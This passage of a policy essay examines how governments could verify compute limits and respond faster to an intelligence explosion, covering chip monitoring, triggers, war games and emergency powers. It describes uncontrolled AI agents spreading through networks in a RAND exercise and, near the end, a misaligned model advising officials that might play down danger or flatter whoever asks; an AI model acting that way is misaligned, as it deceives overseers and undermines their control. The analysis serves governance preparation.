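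Much of this technology either doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined cheat. Declaring and inspecting large data centres would be quickest, because the sites are too big to hide and the methods resemble those in arms control. Monitoring devices would take longer, because each side would have to make sure the other hadn't built in a way to spy.

Features built into chips would take longest. Suppose that, starting two years from now, all new chips sold had them. If the world's computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, those chips would supply about 84% of it two years later. The other 16% would come from older chips, and a government that planned to cheat would use those. If AI takes over all AI research in 2027, as members of the AI Futures Project expect, the first agreement couldn't rely on chips with these features. It would need cruder rules, such as allowing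 the largest sites only to serve customers, with inspectors watching.

Algorithmic progress makes all these methods less effective over time. A three-month run of 10^26 operations today needs roughly 32,000 H100s, whose power draw of tens of megawatts is hard to hide. About 130 chips would be enough after five years if the compute needed fell 3-fold a year, or after two years if it fell 16-fold a year. A site with 130 such chips uses about as much electricity as a supermarket.

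Preventing an intelligence explosion would be easier than stopping anyone from training a dangerous model. With 130 chips, a secret project could train one strong model, but it couldn't run millions of copies or test thousands of ideas at full size. Inspectors who found only the large sites could therefore prevent the fastest kind of race, but a single hidden model could still be capable of serious cyberattacks.

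## How institutions could decide faster

Waiting periods, compute caps and treaties all try to lengthen the warning. Governments can also shorten their own response, and they can start on that without the consent of a company or a rival state. Response time has four stages:

1. Detection: somebody notices the evidence and gets it to people who can act.
2. Agreement: those people decide what the evidence means and whether it is enough.
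3. Authority: they obtain the legal power to act, which may take a new law.
4. Execution: inspectors, engineers or companies put the measure into effect.

### Fast laws and slow ones

The European Union's AI Act took over three years to pass and will be difficult to amend, according to *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The Act's duty to report serious incidents has applied only since August 2026 (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*). The US Congress has moved far faster in emergencies, passing a $700 billion bank rescue in 2008 and about $2.2 trillion of pandemic relief in 2020, each within two weeks of the first proposal.

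| Law | Early evidence to proposal | Proposal to law | Law to first effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rescue, 2008 | 6 months, from the rescue of the bank Bear Stearns | 13 days | 25 days, when money reached the first banks |
| US pandemic relief, 2020 | 7 weeks, from the World Health Organization's emergency declaration | 8 days | about 2 weeks, when payments reached households |
| EU AI Act | no clear starting date | 3 years and 3 months | 2 years, for incident reporting |

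Congress passed both American laws quickly partly because everyone could see the harm. When the House of Representatives voted down the first version of the bank rescue, share prices fell sharply the same day, and the House passed a revised version four days later. Both laws also mainly handed out money, through existing channels. For example, the tax authority already had the bank details of millions of households. Treasury officials had also drafted a bank rescue plan called "Break the Glass" in April 2008, five months before the crash.

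Most of these conditions would be missing at the start of an intelligence explosion. The harm might become visible only after the point of no return. A limit on AI research takes something away from powerful companies, so they would have good reason to dispute the evidence. No agency yet has the staff to enforce such a limit. Of the conditions, only having a plan prepared in advance is easy to copy. The first column of the table is also a warning, because Congress acted quickly only once the damage was obvious, and a virus that doubles every few days gets much harder to contain in seven weeks.

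A quick vote alone would not be enough. In the waiting-period example, the legislature took six months and the inspectors another seven. If the legislature had needed only two weeks, the law would have taken effect after seven and a half months, six weeks before the point of no return on the faster path. But if outsiders had first needed 113 days to confirm the signal, as they did at Anthropic, the law would still have taken effect about two months too late.

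### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the fullest argument for preparing institutions early. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine every discovery and invention of the century after 1925 arriving within ten years. In this scenario, people land on the moon in 1929, and the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. If political events speed up just as much, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

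In reality, people would not speed up along with the technology, so MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version, in which the century lasts its normal length but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice. If technology moved ten times as fast, ten months of progress at today's pace would happen in that month.

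MacAskill and Moorhouse think something like this is likely because each year human research effort grows by less than 5%, while the effective labour of AI models grows more than twentyfold. Once AI contributes as much to research as people do, total research effort would grow at close to the AI rate. Progress would not rise in proportion to effort, though. They expect a smaller speedup where experiments are slow, as in drug development, and someone who agrees with Kapoor and his co-authors would expect the same of most of society. But even a threefold speedup would be hard to handle for a legislature that takes three years to pass a law.

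An obvious reply is that people should work only on alignment. If superintelligent AI turns out misaligned, nothing else will matter, and if it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems better than people can. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. Somebody who searches for new drugs by hand today may find that AI soon makes the work redundant, and they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which would probably arrive late. They would not leave a problem to later AI if any of the following holds:

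- It arrives before AI can help with it. A small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize power, for instance, and would then control any stronger AI that followed.
- The chance to solve it closes early. Treaties take years to negotiate, leaders stay in office for years, and early rules set precedents.
- Work done now would bring AI's help forward, improve it or give more people access to it.

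Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. Before that happens, institutions need to agree on how to share power, set rules against seizing it, and choose who will be in charge. Developers also need to decide early what an AI system should do if, for example, a president gives it an order that may violate the constitution.

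The test is sensible, but applying it means guessing the order in which AI will gain abilities. A government that guesses wrong may spend years on a problem AI would have solved in a week. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that much of the preparation costs little even if nobody needs it. That is true of a draft law or a staff training course, but less true of a standing inspectorate, which needs funding every year and may lose its best people to the companies it inspects.

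### Triggers agreed in advance

Governments could reach agreement much faster if they decided beforehand what evidence would be enough. AI companies already do this through if-then commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company committing to tighten security, restrict a model's use and monitor it in real time if the company finds that the model can meaningfully help novices make weapons of mass destruction. In 2025 several companies announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

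In an if-then commitment, the promised response has to address the danger that triggers it. Amazon's framework includes automated AI research among its thresholds, but Amazon promises only not to release such a model to the public without suitable safeguards. That promise doesn't cover use inside the company, where an intelligence explosion would begin.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments agree on a point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as when AI does 50% of the work of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise, each step may look too small to justify action. Anthropic's closest comparable figure, which counts work AI does with only high-level supervision, was already 26% in August 2026, so there may be little time left to agree on the 50% threshold.

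A trigger can also go off by mistake. Suppose officials check the evidence every three months, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. If every alarm stopped research at all the leading companies, the first false alarm could discredit the system. Two triggers would be safer. Weak evidence would only start the hiring and training of inspectors, and limiting research would require stronger evidence. In the waiting-period example, much of the seven months of preparation could then happen before the main signal, and a false alarm at that stage would cost little more than salaries.

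The opposite failure is a trigger that everyone ignores. Mengesha and colleagues note that companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm when a company has crossed one. Competition also weakens companies' commitments. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, makes any slowdown depend on rivals taking measures that others can verify. A law could remove that excuse by binding every company at once. It could also make a triggered measure take effect automatically unless a named panel rejected it within, say, 14 days. Delay would then no longer favour the measure's opponents, though companies would still try to influence who sat on the panel.

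### A pause to write the rules

Another proposal, sketched in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), is a constitutional convention that governments would call once AI reached a certain level. About 1,000 people, drawn from countries in proportion to population, would decide how to handle the rest of the intelligence explosion. The first round would last a year.

In a later, much shorter version, the United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month once an expert panel, guided by technical and economic indicators, decided that an intelligence explosion was beginning. Other countries that also verifiably paused could send delegates to a convention during that month to draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings and the protection of democracy. The United States would probably still make the final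 decisions.

This would mainly shorten the agreement stage. A fixed date gives politicians an event to organise around instead of a gradual change, and the delegates could use better AI advice than anyone has today. A one-month pause is also a modest sacrifice. If the American lead over China is about four months, the pause would shrink it by a quarter even if China carried on.

But the schedule looks too tight. In 1945, delegates took two months to finish the United Nations Charter in San Francisco, although the great powers had agreed on most of a draft the year before. The US Constitution took almost four months to write, and another nine passed before enough states had ratified it. A one-month convention could work only if others had already drafted the treaties and left the delegates only a few disputed points to settle. Even then, governments would have to ratify the treaties and build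 up inspections. If AI development resumed on day 31, the agreement stage would be over but the authority and execution stages would have barely begun. The pause would therefore have to last at least until the most urgent rules were in force.

The panel would also have to time the convention well. If it acted too early, a month of diplomacy might produce nothing, and few governments would come back for a second convention. But if it waited too long, one country might be so far ahead that it no longer needed anyone's agreement. The proposal suits an explosion that builds up over many months. If the explosion took only weeks, the most important decisions would be made before all the delegates had arrived.

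### Plans and powers for an emergency

An emergency plan can shorten the last two stages by settling who is in charge, what they may do and whom they should call. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, finds that research on losing control of AI deals almost entirely with prevention. He separates incidents in which people could regain control at extreme cost from those in which they could not regain it at all. A response plan helps only with the first kind. For the second, governments would need to make important targets harder for an AI system to attack before an incident begins.

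China has a head start in one respect because it handles natural disasters, major accidents and disease outbreaks with a single four-phase system: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a Chinese standards committee has adopted such a framework for AI emergencies. The paper proposes capability tests, thresholds and planned safeguards for the first two phases.

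Planners often prepare for the wrong emergency. An influenza pandemic topped the United Kingdom's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the government did not prepare for a virus that people could spread without symptoms, as they did with Covid. Mengesha and colleagues therefore start from what a government must be able to do, such as cutting off an AI system's computing power, and check each ability against 28 varied scenarios. In a pilot, they rated 13 abilities and judged that a government could not improvise 12 of them in time. Some scenarios in which people lose control of AI required as many as 12 abilities at once. If a government had a 90% chance of having each of those 12 ready, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 28% chance of having all 12 ready.

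In the pilot, the team rated only 13 of the 65 abilities on its list, and at most two people rated each one. Getting institutions to work together came out near the top under most of the strategies a government might choose. If that result holds up, officials could start on coordination before they settle how much risk to accept. Naming a lead agency for each type of crisis costs almost nothing. In the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the Covid pandemic, governments built their networks of contacts only after the trouble had started.

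Emergency powers are easier to grant than to take back. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later because successive presidents renewed it. A government with the power to shut down data centres might be tempted to use it to punish a company or help its competitor. The law could limit such powers to particular kinds of work and make them expire after 60 days unless the legislature voted to renew them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, AI companies and data-centre operators develop ways to pause specific AI research jobs. Such a pause would not interrupt services for hospitals and other customers, so officials would be less afraid to order one.

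### What officials did in war games

War games show where a response stalls. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times in 2025, with current and former US officials and policy analysts playing the president's senior security advisers. In the game, the players first learned that a cyberattack by an unknown attacker had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A game week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread through computer systems worldwide.

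The players could hardly choose a response until they knew who was responsible for the attack. They saw an attack by China as an act of war that called for military preparations, but if a rogue AI was behind it, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks, and they could not do both. They also found that the United States had no plan for such an event and little ability to shut down infected robots, vehicles and power systems. Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. A government could approve those steps in advance and take them while its analysts were still trying to identify the attacker.

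European officials got stuck at an earlier stage. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes games in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. Their governments had also funded the developer, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake. They lost most of their leverage when a second model with similar abilities appeared that anyone could download for free, and international negotiations were too slow to help.

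These games all began with an attack that had already happened. In the larger series described in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), 119 participants in ten exercises also responded to something that had already happened, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. It is probably harder to act on an ominous trend inside a company before anyone has been hurt. Chan and colleagues want governments to simulate an intelligence explosion.

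A two-hour game also leaves out most of the response time, such as waiting for a court ruling or hiring 50 inspectors. To learn its real response time, a government could run part of the exercise at normal speed. It could send a made-up warning to the responsible agency on an ordinary working day and count the days until somebody with the power to act had read it. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that leading AI companies hold war games about a public backlash against their products. Officials who practise less may face companies that have already rehearsed their side of the argument.

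### AI advisers in government

AI could speed up the response, especially detection and agreement. It could search company reports for signs of an acceleration, compare them with earlier figures, and draft rules overnight. MacAskill and Moorhouse observed in 2025 that officials in sensitive jobs in the United States and Britain could not easily use the best models available to the public. They recommend changing purchasing and confidentiality rules and training staff before a crisis, because people who have never worked with AI advice are unlikely to trust it during one.

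AI may save less time than enthusiasts expect. Suppose a legislature spends six months on a law, with two months for analysis and drafting and four for hearings, bargaining and votes. If AI makes the analysis and drafting ten times as fast, the law still takes more than four months. AI could also help negotiators find a compromise sooner, but elected representatives would still need time to persuade one another and their voters.

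Using AI to simulate a crisis is riskier than using it to summarise documents. In a war game run by a language model, the model may determine both what an opponent tries and whether it succeeds. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no such game should guide policy or crisis response without an auditable case that it is safe to rely on. Otherwise officials might prepare for an opponent unlike any real one, or blame the model for a decision they had already made.

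The most awkward problem is that the government would be asking for advice from the systems it is supposed to govern. If an agency used a company's newest model to judge whether that company should stop its research, a misaligned model might play down the danger. An honest model could still mislead officials if it had learned to agree with whoever was asking. The company could also withdraw the service or change the model during a dispute. Asking models from several developers would help, unless they had similar training and shared the same faults. For the most important judgments, an agency might do better with an older model on its own computers. The older model would give weaker advice, but the company could not alter the model, and staff would have had a year or two to learn where it goes wrong.
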